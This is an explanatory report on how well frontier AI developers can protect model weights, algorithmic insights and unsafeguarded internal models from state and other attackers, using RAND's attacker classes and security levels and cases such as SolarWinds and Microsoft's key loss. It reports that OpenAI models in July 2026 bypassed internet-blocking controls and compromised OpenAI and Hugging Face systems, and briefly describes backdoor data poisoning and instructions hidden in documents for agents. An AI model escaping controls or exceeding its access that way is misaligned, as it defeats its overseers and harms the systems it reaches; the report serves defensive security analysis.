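# Whether Technology Companies' Security Is Good Enough to Protect Advanced AI

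## What AI companies have to protect, and from whom

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models of their time. Like any technology company, they have to protect customer data, source code and bank accounts. Unlike most companies, they also have to protect trained models, which are very expensive to produce but can be copied like any other file, and the knowledge needed to make the next ones. Governments, criminals and competitors would like to get hold of these, and some would settle for damaging them.

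Security matters more as AI models become more capable. Several frontier developers are openly trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, defines AGI as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. A company with such a system would own something of great military and economic value, and would probably keep it on computers connected, at least indirectly, to the internet. Experts disagree about whether even very good corporate security could protect it.

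### The four things to protect

Training sets the values of the billions of numbers inside a model, called its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study from the nonprofit American research organisation RAND, describes them as the "learnable parameters that encode the core intelligence of an AI". They are stored as a very large file, and a copy works exactly as well as the original. Bengio and colleagues estimate that leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. A thief avoids that cost and pays only for the computers to run the model.

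A thief can also remove the safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and they watch for customers who misuse them. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing, and can run it where the developer can't monitor its use. The developer also can't recall the weights once copies have spread.

The value of these assets is limited because some developers publish the weights of their models for anyone to download. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones. On that estimate, stealing the weights of a current product gives a thief a head start of some months. That lead still matters because during those months the developer knows what a new model can do and the rest of the world has not yet prepared for it.

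Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how that make models better or cheaper. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), the term includes ways to design and train a model, improve it after its main training, and run it faster. The paper's example of a valuable insight is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique in which people rate a model's answers and the ratings steer further training. Stealing this technique before its inventors published it would not have given the thief a working model, but it would have improved every language model the thief later trained.

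So a stolen insight takes longer to become useful than a stolen model, and may stay useful for longer. A thief needs chips, data and engineers to apply it, but one without them could still sell it to someone who has them. Between 2012 and 2023, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold gain each year. A rival that steals a year's worth of such progress saves roughly the cost of tripling its stock of chips.

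Insights are harder to guard than weights, which a company can keep on a few closely monitored servers, because they are spread across code, slides, chat messages and researchers' memories. Some of the best ideas can also be explained briefly. Experts at a 2025 RAND workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which nearly all modern language models rely on, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

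AI companies have to protect their models from both theft and tampering. *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (Ladish and Heim, 2022) starts from the definition of information security used by NIST, the US standards agency, which covers modification, disruption and destruction as well as unauthorised access. For AI, this means protecting the integrity of models and their training, so that the finished model is the one its developer meant to make. An intruder could poison the training data by adding examples that teach the model a behaviour the intruder has chosen, or could alter the training code or the weights themselves.

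An attacker who tampers with a model might simply want to spoil a training run and set a competitor back by months. A more patient attacker might prefer a hidden change. Suppose that a model writes software for banks and ministries, and that someone has trained it to leave a certain kind of flaw whenever a certain phrase appears in the request. That person then has a way into any system that contains the flaw, and the developer may unknowingly go on selling the model. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. The priority this group scored as most important was a national policy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets.

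The last thing to protect is access to versions of a model that run without safeguards. Developers keep such versions in house because testers who want to know how much harm a model could do have to stop it from refusing. For example, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a highly capable research model that the company ran internally in July 2026 "under reduced safeguards". An attacker with a stolen login to a model like that can question it until somebody notices and cancels the login, without having to smuggle out a huge file.

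These in-house models are often more capable than any model on sale. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The two companies saw no immediate threat to the public, but they withheld their methods and tightened security around their most capable models. An outsider with a login to one of those models a few months earlier could have used it to look for the same weaknesses, and would have had no reason to warn anyone.

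### Who might attack

RAND ranks attackers by resources in five classes, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. For readers new to the subject, it is easier to group attackers by who they are and what they want.

Amateurs have little money and often no clear plan, but they get further than one would expect. In 2020 a few people, probably teenagers, persuaded some Twitter employees to give up their passwords and took over the accounts of Elon Musk and Bill Gates. Ladish and Heim cite this case and a break-in at the chip designer NVIDIA by a group named Lapsus$, which may also have been the work of teenagers. Small, skilled groups can do more. In September 2026 CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported that three security researchers from a small firm in India had used a competitor's AI to break into OpenAI.

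Criminal groups want money, usually through ransom or extortion, and stealing an unreleased model would give them strong leverage over the company that built it. In 2022, Ladish and Heim judged that securing an AI project against ordinary criminals was difficult, and that securing one against states was extraordinarily difficult.

Rival companies that want to catch up may not need to break in. They can buy access to a model, collect its answers in bulk and train their own model on them. This practice, called distillation, copies some of a model's ability without access to its weights. By April 2026, American developers were worried enough that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about distillation attempts by Chinese competitors, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

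An insider is someone with legitimate access who misuses it or is used by someone else. For example, an engineer might copy training code to a private account before leaving for a competitor. Others join a company already intending to misuse their access. In its stock market listing documents, Anthropic told investors that people had sought jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that states and competitors might put pressure on staff after they join (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Insiders can also help attackers unknowingly, for instance through careless talk. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated this and the other routes through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including the weakest.

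States have the most reasons to attack and the most means. Ladish and Heim list military uses of AI and ordinary economic espionage as reasons, but they were most concerned that a government may come to believe that AGI will decide its standing against its rivals, much as governments once feared that an enemy would build the atomic bomb first. That belief would be enough to prompt spying, whether or not it is correct. A state can also combine all the methods above, since it can pay criminals, plant employees and pressure the relatives of people who already work at the company. Smaller states can buy much of the technical skill on the open market.

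AI itself is the newest threat on the list. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line, with little or no human supervision. Agents that work inside a frontier developer have accounts and permissions much as employees do. An outsider might trick an agent into misusing its access, for instance by hiding instructions in a document that the agent reads. An agent might also do damage with no outsider involved. In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models bypassed the controls that kept them off the internet and compromised parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models for others. OpenAI described the actions as misaligned with the goals of the tasks it had set.

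### Some terms for how attackers get in

A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers can use before its maker knows of it or has a fix. Pegasus, a spy program that the Israeli firm NSO Group sells to governments, has used such flaws to take full control of an iPhone without the owner tapping anything. Installing every update did not protect owners from these attacks, because Apple had not yet fixed the flaws. Ladish and Heim note that the price ran to millions of dollars, which a government can easily afford but a gang would struggle to pay.

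In a supply-chain attack, the intruder gets in through something the target buys or borrows from others. For example, a developer at an AI company might install a browser plugin designed to copy source code from the laptop. AI companies use a great deal of outside code. The core of the Linux operating system alone has more than 20 million lines, and outsiders wrote nearly all of them.

An air gap means that a computer has no network connection to the outside world. A laboratory might keep its most sensitive machine in a locked room with no cable to the internet, so a spy would have to persuade someone to carry in an infected memory stick. The controls that failed at OpenAI in July were weaker than an air gap, since they left a path to the internet that the models found.

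Dwell time is how long an intruder stays inside before the victim finds out. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face on 11 July and the firm shut them out two days later, so the dwell time was at most two days. A patient spy who attracts less attention may go undetected for much longer.

### The worry and the question

Ladish and Heim gave an early and fairly full statement of the problem in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT. Ladish worked on Anthropic's security team at the time and Heim on AI policy at GovAI, a research centre. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-3 paper had 31 authors, each with a laptop and some access to the models, and that most past attempts to protect systems of this complexity had failed even when the stakes were high, citing the Manhattan Project as an example. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI,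 made the case much more angrily and in terms of national rivalry. In his view American companies were all but handing the secrets of AGI to China, and the algorithmic secrets needed protection years before the weights did.

The companies have since done a good deal to improve their security. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, made an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years its head of corporate security, and has a former director of the National Security Agency on its board. Meta keeps its most advanced AI group in a building that other staff cannot enter. Constantin, citing Financial Times reporting, adds that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence services for jobs that involve monitoring its own employees. Few private firms go to such lengths, and it is reasonable to start by assuming that frontier developers, with their money and their ability to hire top engineers, are among the best-defended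 companies anywhere.

An opposing view is that this may be the wrong comparison, because no company has yet had to hold off the intelligence services of major states for years, over something this valuable. Gekker and colleagues write that the threat from states is more than any single company can address alone. Some of them work for Irregular, a firm that sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclose this interest. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, whose study RAND funded from its own income and from donations, reach a similar conclusion. They write that a company can reach the lower levels of protection with good industry practice, but may need a government's help for some measures at the highest levels. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026), published the day the two companies made their announcement about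 cryptography, covers a report that found neither had sufficient protection against sophisticated attacks by China and other states.

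## What "adequate" security means

A company's security is adequate if the chance that a given attacker gets a given asset within a given period is no larger than people will tolerate. Anyone who calls a company's security good enough has therefore assumed, often without saying so, what it is protecting, who might attack, how long the defences have to hold, and how large a chance of loss is tolerable.

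The same defences can be adequate or inadequate depending on these choices, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a company's defences leave criminals a 3% chance each year of stealing a certain model, and leave a major state that tries its hardest a 30% chance. Free models will match this one in ten months, and the company will accept a 5% chance of theft before then. The chance that criminals steal it within ten months is about 2.5%, so the defences are adequate against them. If the model has to stay secret for three years, that chance rises to almost 9%, and the same defences are inadequate. They are also inadequate against the state, which has a 26% chance of success within the ten months. If the model could help someone build a biological weapon, the public might accept a chance of 1% at most, so even the 2.5% chance of theft by criminals would be too high.

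How long a model needs protection depends on what a thief would do with it. In a podcast interview, Sella Nevo, lead author of the RAND study on model weights, agreed that when countries compete for the most capable AI, stolen weights lose value as better models come out, though a theft might still save the thief years (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He worried more about misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after newer models replace it. In that case, the weights need protection until the same ability is available to everyone anyway, or until the world has found some defence against it.

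The tolerable chance of loss is the hardest of the four to settle, because the company bears only part of the loss. It would lose a product and some of its lead, but other people might suffer from whatever the thief did with the model. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore accept more risk than the public would. In practice, companies decide this for themselves in voluntary frameworks such as the Responsible Scaling Policy, whose third version Anthropic (2026) released in February. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), a paper on military AI, objects that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over life-and-death decisions about risk and so bypassed democratic processes. The objection also applies to theft, because being able to estimate how likely a theft is gives a security team no special standing to decide how much risk the public should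 accept.

### Five classes of attacker

The scale that AI companies and their critics cite most often comes from RAND (2024), which covers attackers and defences but leaves others to decide what chance of loss is tolerable. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier developers and six government information security specialists, and collected published cases of real attacks. They then sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity (OC) by the people, time and money behind them.

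| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited training | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Their own hacking tools |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, or an insider's access |
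| OC4 | 100 people skilled in hacking, spying and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | A state's legal cover and its power to intercept communications |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, with skills years ahead of what is publicly known | Years | Up to $1 billion | All of that, plus access built up over decades |

The classes describe operations, so one organisation can run operations of several classes. A skilled criminal group's indiscriminate attack on thousands of targets is an OC2 operation, but a months-long attack by the same group on a single company is OC3. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. A frontier developer should therefore expect OC4 operations. Whether it also faces OC5 operations depends on whether a government considers it one of its few most important targets.

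RAND put insiders and criminal syndicates in the same class of attacker because defending against either costs about the same. They otherwise have little in common. A disgruntled researcher has no budget or hacking tools, but may already be able to open the file.

### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct ways to reach a model's weights or get closer to them, in nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, using stolen logins, breaking the access controls, and bypassing them, for instance by finding a forgotten copy of the weights. The others cover attacks specific to AI, eavesdropping and other ways into isolated networks, physical break-ins, attacks through suppliers, and recruiting or coercing staff. Most of the vectors have been used in real attacks. The researchers included a vector if they found a real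 case, if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public, or if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely.

Experts then estimated how likely one operation of each class would be to succeed with each vector. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, each further point adds 20 percentage points, and 5 means more than 80%. These are some of the scores:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
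|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a known flaw that the target has not fixed | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Tricking staff into giving access | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching into an air-gapped network | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Reading secrets from a machine's power use, noise or radio emissions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
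| Military takeover of the site | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

An OC5 operation scores 5 on 20 of the 38 vectors, OC4 on nine, OC3 on two, and the two weakest classes on none. Nine vectors get the lowest score for every class below OC4 and a higher score for states (the number is eight in the study's text and about a dozen in its summary). These include getting an agent hired, armed break-ins, and deliberate backdoors in security products. A company that has dealt only with criminals has had little reason to prepare for such attacks.

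The scores assume that the victim is an average technology company with only basic protection, and a frontier developer should do better than that. The experts also counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remained, so a score of 5 does not mean an 80% chance of losing the model. But each score covers a single operation, and attackers can try again. RAND also assumed that states have methods nobody has yet discovered, and warned that the estimates could easily be too low. The scores for OC4 and OC5, the attackers that matter most here, are the least reliable, because the experts agreed much less about them than about OC1 to OC3, where they agreed fairly well.

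### What each security level requires

Each security level (SL) should stop the attacker class of the same number. RAND gave each level a list of controls, which adds to the lists for the levels below it. As a starting point, RAND placed each defence against an attack vector at the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 on that vector. For example, OC3 scores 1 on getting an agent hired and OC4 scores 3, so specific defences against it start at SL4. The researchers then adjusted the lists over several rounds with the experts.

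A company reaches SL1 by using modern cloud services sensibly. Staff log in with a second factor, screens lock, the company installs updates reasonably often, and new employees get basic security training. This stops only the most trivial attacks. At SL2 the company does all the standard things thoroughly, but it still doesn't account for insiders. It keeps weights only on servers and never on laptops, guards its data centres, gives staff physical security keys for sensitive logins, and pays outsiders who find and report flaws.

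At SL3 the company has to assume an attacker may already be inside. Staff work with the weights through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. The company plants decoys to catch intruders and runs a programme to detect insider threats. It also hires an elite outside team to attack its systems and gives that team access to its designs and code.

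SL4 changes how people work. The company isolates the servers that hold the weights and installs hardware that limits how fast data can leave them. It bans personal devices near the servers, occasionally tests employees' integrity, and vets its investors. It also uses confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in a chip's memory while the chip processes it, so that someone who controls the rest of the machine still cannot read the weights. Experts argued heatedly about the limit on outgoing data. Some thought it would be extremely useful and hardly disrupt legitimate work, while others thought it would be ineffective and very disruptive.

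At SL5, the weights sit on a network with no outside connection, except where a model is serving users. Nobody enters without supervision. The company makes its own software and hardware or gets them from an extremely reliable source. It also gives executives and key staff personal protection. Security comes before keeping the service running, so if something breaks in the isolated network, engineers are not allowed to plug in an outside device to fix it.

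RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because a state may hold many zero-days. If each layer let an intruder through half the time, independently of the others, the intruder would get through two layers 25% of the time, four about 6% of the time and eight about 0.4% of the time. Real layers are rarely that independent. For example, if one administrator manages all eight, an intruder who takes over that administrator's account could get through all of them.

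### Why SL5 was out of reach

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible". A company that sells access to a model has to connect it to the internet, and the researchers did not believe that off-the-shelf products and normal industry practice could protect a connected system from a determined and capable state. Some of the protections they wanted did not exist yet. Banks keep encryption keys in sealed devices that use the keys without revealing them, but no equivalent existed for running a large model. Confidential computing was not ready for everyday use. RAND thought developing and installing the critical measures might take about five years, perhaps with help from national security agencies, and doubted that anyone would start without being pushed.

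Two years later, part of that verdict has changed. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes buildings designed from the start to run finished models at SL5, with links that can physically carry data in only one direction and mathematical proofs that key components behave as intended. The report concludes that such a centre can be built today with proven technology. Because it would have limited connectivity, fixed software and little physical access, the report recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The design is a poor fit for training and research, where staff change code constantly and need to look inside the models. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) hope to make SL5 achievable for frontier developers more generally by 2028 or 2029.

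All of this concerns theft. The 2024 study leaves out sabotage and poisoned training data, so a company could in principle reach a high level on its scale while an intruder secretly altered its next model.

### Protecting know-how

The 2024 levels also don't cover the knowledge needed to make the next model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended them to algorithmic insights in July 2026, using the same five attacker classes and listing 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Most of the vectors carry over, but six are new. Five of these rely on someone watching, listening or remembering: surveillance from outside, surveillance from inside, looking over a shoulder, drawing a secret out of someone in conversation, and learning it from a former employee. The sixth is poisoning training data so that a model later reveals the company's own secrets.

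Model weights are easier to protect from theft than ideas, largely because the files are so big. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte and hardware limits outgoing traffic to 100 kilobytes a second. Copying the whole file would take almost four months, which gives the company time to notice. A two-page description of a new training method would pass through the same link in a fraction of a second.

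People can also use a model without being able to read its weights, as customers do every day, but a researcher has to understand a training method to improve it. Employees who leave keep what they know even after the company cancels their logins.

The main defence is therefore to limit how many people know the whole of anything important. At the second insight level, a company shares sensitive research only with the teams that need it. At the third, it sets up formal compartments with codewords, access lists and separate confidentiality agreements, and bans personal devices from AI research. The fourth level adds encryption between compartments, soundproof rooms, limits on foreign travel, false documents that reveal who leaked them, and compulsory holidays, because some schemes come to light only when the person running them is away. At the fifth, nobody can work in more than one of the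 most sensitive compartments or work on the insights remotely, and some staff may have to live on site.

These levels supplement the ones for weights, and a company can choose a different level for each. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 because it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. That may well be a common choice, because the upper insight levels hinder the research they protect. Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, which compartments are designed to keep apart.

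The insight levels are based on less evidence than the 2024 study. Twenty experts judged each vector on a yes-or-no scale, which the researchers then converted into scores from 1 to 5. The experts disagreed about physical measures such as soundproofing. Some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these were necessary or worth the money, while most from the intelligence world thought them essential against states. They disagreed less about cost than this suggests, since those who wanted strong security accepted that it would be expensive, and those who stressed the expense generally didn't deny the need for it. They differed over how much disruption a lower chance of loss is worth, which a list of controls can't settle.

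### Several companies at once

So far the question has been whether one company can protect one model. For the public it may matter more whether anyone steals such a model from any of the companies that have one. If each of *m* companies has a chance *p* of a theft each year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that all of them get through *n* years safely is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *mn* times. The chance of at least one theft is the rest:

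1 − (1 − *p*)^(*mn*)

A company with a 5% chance of a theft each year has about a 14% chance of at least one within three years. Four such companies together have a 46% chance of at least one theft in that time. To keep the combined chance at 10%, each would have to cut its yearly chance to below 0.9%. The 5% is only an illustration, since nobody has a reliable figure, but the combined chance is much higher than the individual one for any plausible value.

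The same arithmetic applies to the people inside a company. Nevo doubted that any chief executive has 50 employees whom they trust with 98% confidence not to steal the weights. If 50 such employees could all copy the weights, the chance that none of them would steal them would be about 36%. With ten employees, it would be about 82%. This helps explain why some of the experts RAND interviewed wanted to cut the number of people with access to the low tens, though others called that unnecessary or unworkable.

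Thefts at different companies are unlikely to be independent. Frontier developers buy chips, cloud services and software from many of the same suppliers, so one compromised supplier can expose them all. In the SolarWinds attack, which Nevo describes to Rodriguez and Harris, spies put a backdoor into one firm's software updates. The backdoor reached 18,000 organisations, and the spies exploited it in more than 200 of them. If models could be stolen only through shared events like this, the chance of at least one theft in three years would drop from 46% back to 14%, but the thief would get all four companies' models. If shared events account for two of the five percentage points of each company's annual risk, and separate events for the rest, the chance is about 35%.

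Uncertainty about the true figure has a similar effect. Suppose 5% is the midpoint between two guesses, and the true figure, which is the same for every company, is equally likely to be 1% or 9%. The chance of at least one theft is then about 40%, which is the average of an 11% chance if the true figure is 1% and a 68% chance if it is 9%.

One weak company can account for most of the risk. If three companies each have a 1% chance of theft per year and the fourth has a 17% chance, the average is still 5%. The chance of at least one theft in three years is then 48%, and the chance of a theft from the weak company is 43%. Perfect security at the other three would lower the total only to 43%, while raising the weak company to their current standard would lower it to 11%. Real attackers also choose their targets, so better security at one company may send them to another. How much this matters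 depends on what the weakest company holds. If its models are a year behind, a thief who wants the best will still have to try the others. If they are nearly as good, its security more or less determines how secure the whole industry is.

### Objections to the scale

Adequate security does not have to be perfect. Many security specialists would say that no defence is fully proof against a state, and they may be right. Some of those whom RAND interviewed claimed that no system could ever be a serious obstacle to an OC5 operation, while others thought that SL3 would hold against everyone. Even SL5, as RAND defines it, only "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. Stopping everything below OC5 is still very valuable, because a state that can run 100 lesser operations a year then has to use one of its few OC5 operations on this target.

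The objection does hold for models whose theft nobody could tolerate. If the public will accept a 1% chance of theft and the best defences leave a 10% chance, then no level on the scale is adequate, and the only choices left are to delay building the model or to prepare for others having it. A state could also do more than OC5 assumes. OC5's budget of $1 billion is only a few times what a leading model costs to develop, and a government that expected AGI to decide its place in the world could spend far more.

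Another complaint is that the levels measure policy on paper. A company can write a rule for every control on the list and still leave a way in that no rule covers. It may also find the real requirement too expensive, install something weaker and call it equivalent. RAND anticipated some of this. It describes its lists as a guide for security teams, not a complete standard or a compliance regime. It also warns that extra effort against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere, so a company with nearly all the SL4 controls and one forgotten copy of the weights may be no safer than a company at SL1. The lists include tests as well as rules. At SL4, for example, the company has to keep trying to steal its own weights, by hand and with automated tools.

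A company can also claim a level without following the list. Google DeepMind describes its security levels as "generally aligned" with RAND's, and explains that this refers to goals and principles, not specific controls. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls that qualifier vague. Google DeepMind's approach can be defended, since a good team may reach the same goal by other means. But an outsider who can check whether a company has installed a control can hardly check whether its security would stop a foreign intelligence service. A claim about goals therefore needs stronger evidence than a claim about controls, such as results from tests by independent attackers with enough time and money to resemble real ones.

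The words "likely" and "plausibly" in the definitions also cover a wide range of probabilities. One reasonable reading of SL5 is that a top-priority operation would have an 80 to 90% chance of failing over two years. If four companies all reached SL5 in this sense, and each faced its own such operation, the chance of at least one theft within the two years would be between 34% and 59%.

That calculation assumes that every company is the target of one of the world's few OC5 operations. If some are not, the chance is lower. The figure of 80 to 90% is also only a judgement, and some specialists think it far too optimistic for a file that a company uses every day. Still, a probability over a stated period is more useful than a label, because people can argue about it, combine it across companies and compare it with the chance of loss they are willing to accept.

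## How well-defended organisations have fared against state attackers

States were breaking into well-defended organisations long before frontier AI models existed. Google, Microsoft and the CIA all had money, skilled security staff and good reason to expect spies, yet all three have lost closely guarded secrets. People who doubt that AI companies can keep out a state often cite such cases.

### Google, 2009

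In mid-December 2009, Google found intruders in its corporate network. A month later, Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) reported an attack from China in which some of the company's intellectual property was stolen. The attackers had also tried to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, but saw only subject lines and account details in two of them. They had also targeted at least 20 other large companies. They got in through a flaw in Internet Explorer that someone had probably discovered more than a year earlier, according to The Washington Times (2010).

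The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) much later gave more detail on what the group wanted. The board was a panel of officials and industry specialists that investigated major incidents for the government. Google told it that the group had looked for the source code behind account logins, the engineers who worked on that code, and the places where companies kept the cryptographic keys that logins depend on.

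Google rebuilt its login system in response. Where possible, it now records every credential it issues in a database, so it can detect forged ones because they have no entry. It replaces keys automatically and uses physical devices as a second login factor. It also adopted "zero trust" networks, in which a computer gets no special privileges just for being inside the company.

### SolarWinds, 2019 to 2020

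SolarWinds, a Texas firm that sells network management software, wasn't known for strong security, but its customers included several of the best-defended organisations in the world.

Russia's foreign intelligence service was inside SolarWinds for at least nine months before October 2019, when it tested whether it could insert code into the company's Orion software. Between March and June 2020, SolarWinds unknowingly sent out updates that contained a backdoor. According to the company's *An investigative update of the cyberattack*, the intruders altered the software while an automated system was assembling it and left the stored source code unchanged, so an engineer who reread the source would have found nothing wrong. Five months into its investigation, the company still didn't know how the intruders had first got in.

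Up to 18,000 customers downloaded the updates. Nevo has said the spies went on to exploit more than 200 of them, but SolarWinds estimates fewer than 100. *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, repeats the lower figure and counts nine federal agencies among the victims.

One victim was FireEye, a security firm that other companies called in after break-ins. The spies took the tools it used to test its clients' defences, DW reported. FireEye also discovered the campaign, after an alert in late November 2020 that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. FireEye told Congress that this often happens when a popular new phone comes out, but this time its staff investigated, and more than 100 employees ended up working on the case. The chairman of the Senate intelligence committee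 complained that the government's multibillion-dollar cybersecurity effort had missed the whole campaign until FireEye found it, according to The Washington Times (2021).

Microsoft was another victim. The spies read its closely guarded source code for verifying users' identities, according to Lincoln Daily News' *SolarWinds, Microsoft, FireEye, CrowdStrike defend actions in major hack* (2021).

SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments, each with different logins, and compares the results. To go undetected, an intruder would have to make the same change in all three. ITPro's *SolarWinds details 'next generation' software development process* calls the company's old process commonplace in the industry at the time. GAO warned that the spies might still have undiscovered ways into the victims' networks.

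### Microsoft's signing key, 2023

When someone logs in to an online service, the service issues a token, a small piece of data signed with a secret key. Whoever has the key can sign tokens in anybody's name. In 2023 a Chinese group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used one of Microsoft's keys to read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador in Beijing. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Google's analysts have linked it to the attack on Google in 2009.

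Microsoft had made the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and meant to retire it in March 2021. But it still changed such keys by hand, and that year it stopped changing them at all after a manual change led to a large outage. It had no alert for old keys still in use. A separate software flaw then let a token signed with the consumer key open business and government mailboxes. Together, the key and the flaw gave the group access to almost any mailbox on Microsoft's Exchange Online service.

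The State Department detected the intrusion in June 2023 through an alert, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, that its own analysts had written to flag unusual access to mailboxes. The alert had given false alarms before, but the analysts investigated anyway and called Microsoft. The alert relied on detailed logs that Microsoft sold only with a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had.

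Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how the group had obtained the key. In September 2023 it published a post describing what it called the most probable one, that the key had ended up in a file saved during a system crash. It soon realised that it had found no such file, but did not correct the post until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. Nine months after the intrusion was discovered, Microsoft still didn't know how or when it had lost the key, or whether the group had taken others.

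The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The first of its seven reasons was a string of avoidable errors. Another was that other large cloud providers had learned from the 2009 attacks and had controls that could have blocked or detected this one. Microsoft cancelled the stolen key, replaced others, fixed the flaw and improved its monitoring. In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Joyce (2024), a member of the board, credited the company with significant effort since then.

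### Microsoft's email, 2023 to 2024

In late November 2023 the Russian service behind the SolarWinds campaign got into Microsoft again. It tried a few likely passwords on a small number of accounts, slowly enough to avoid attention, and guessed the password of an old test account that had no second login factor. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) describes how the spies then used the account to take over an old test application that had high privileges in the company's real network, and used that application to give themselves access to staff mailboxes. They hid their traffic among ordinary home internet connections.

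The spies read the email of Microsoft's senior leaders and of people in its security and legal departments. At first they were looking for what the company knew about them. Microsoft's security team noticed the intrusion on 12 January 2024, about seven weeks after it began. A week later, Microsoft (2024) reported that it had found no evidence that the spies had reached source code, customers' systems or AI systems. In March, Microsoft (2024) disclosed that the spies had used information from the stolen emails to get into some source code repositories and internal systems, and that they were still trying to get further.

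ITPro's *Sneak-and-peek Midnight Blizzard attack highlights “worrying flaws” in Microsoft security processes* points out that Microsoft had publicly warned of Midnight Blizzard's password guessing in 2021. A new account of the same kind would have had a second login factor by default, but nobody had added one to the old account that the group broke into. Microsoft promised to bring its old systems up to current standards even where this disrupted its business.

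### The CIA's hacking tools, 2016

An employee, not a foreign intruder, took the CIA's hacking tools by copying files from the unit that builds them. On RAND's scale, a lone insider belongs to the third class of attacker, well below a state. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) called it the largest data loss in the agency's history. The employee took at least 180 gigabytes, according to excerpts that Senator Ron Wyden made public, and possibly as much as 34 terabytes, according to The Hill's *Newly unclassified report finds CIA security failures led to massive 2017 breach*.

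FCW's *Lax cybersecurity at CIA unit led to Vault 7 leaks* (2020) reported that staff in the unit shared administrator passwords and that nothing stopped anyone from plugging in a memory stick. The system also kept no proper record of what its users did. The CIA learned of the theft a year later, when WikiLeaks began to publish the material, according to TechTarget. If the employee who took the material had given it to a foreign government that kept quiet, the CIA might never have known.

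The task force blamed the unit for prioritising building cyber weapons over securing its own systems, and the agency for being slow to adopt safeguards that it knew it needed after breaches elsewhere in government. A company racing to release its next model is under much the same pressure to put security second. Outsiders can't tell how much the CIA has fixed, because the public version of the report is heavily redacted.

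### Choosing a comparison

Predicting from past cases requires deciding which cases are similar enough to count, a group statisticians call the reference class. An insurer estimating a 25-year-old motorcycle racer's chance of an accident will get a much higher figure from the records of racers than from the records of all 25-year-olds, even if both sets are accurate. AI companies pose the same problem because they resemble several kinds of organisation but match none of them closely.

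| Reference class | How AI companies are similar | How they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Large technology firms | Products connected to the internet, code that changes daily, staff used to open access | The older firms have decades of old systems to look after |
| Banks | Rich targets that spend heavily on security | Most thieves want money, and a bank can sometimes stop or reverse a transfer |
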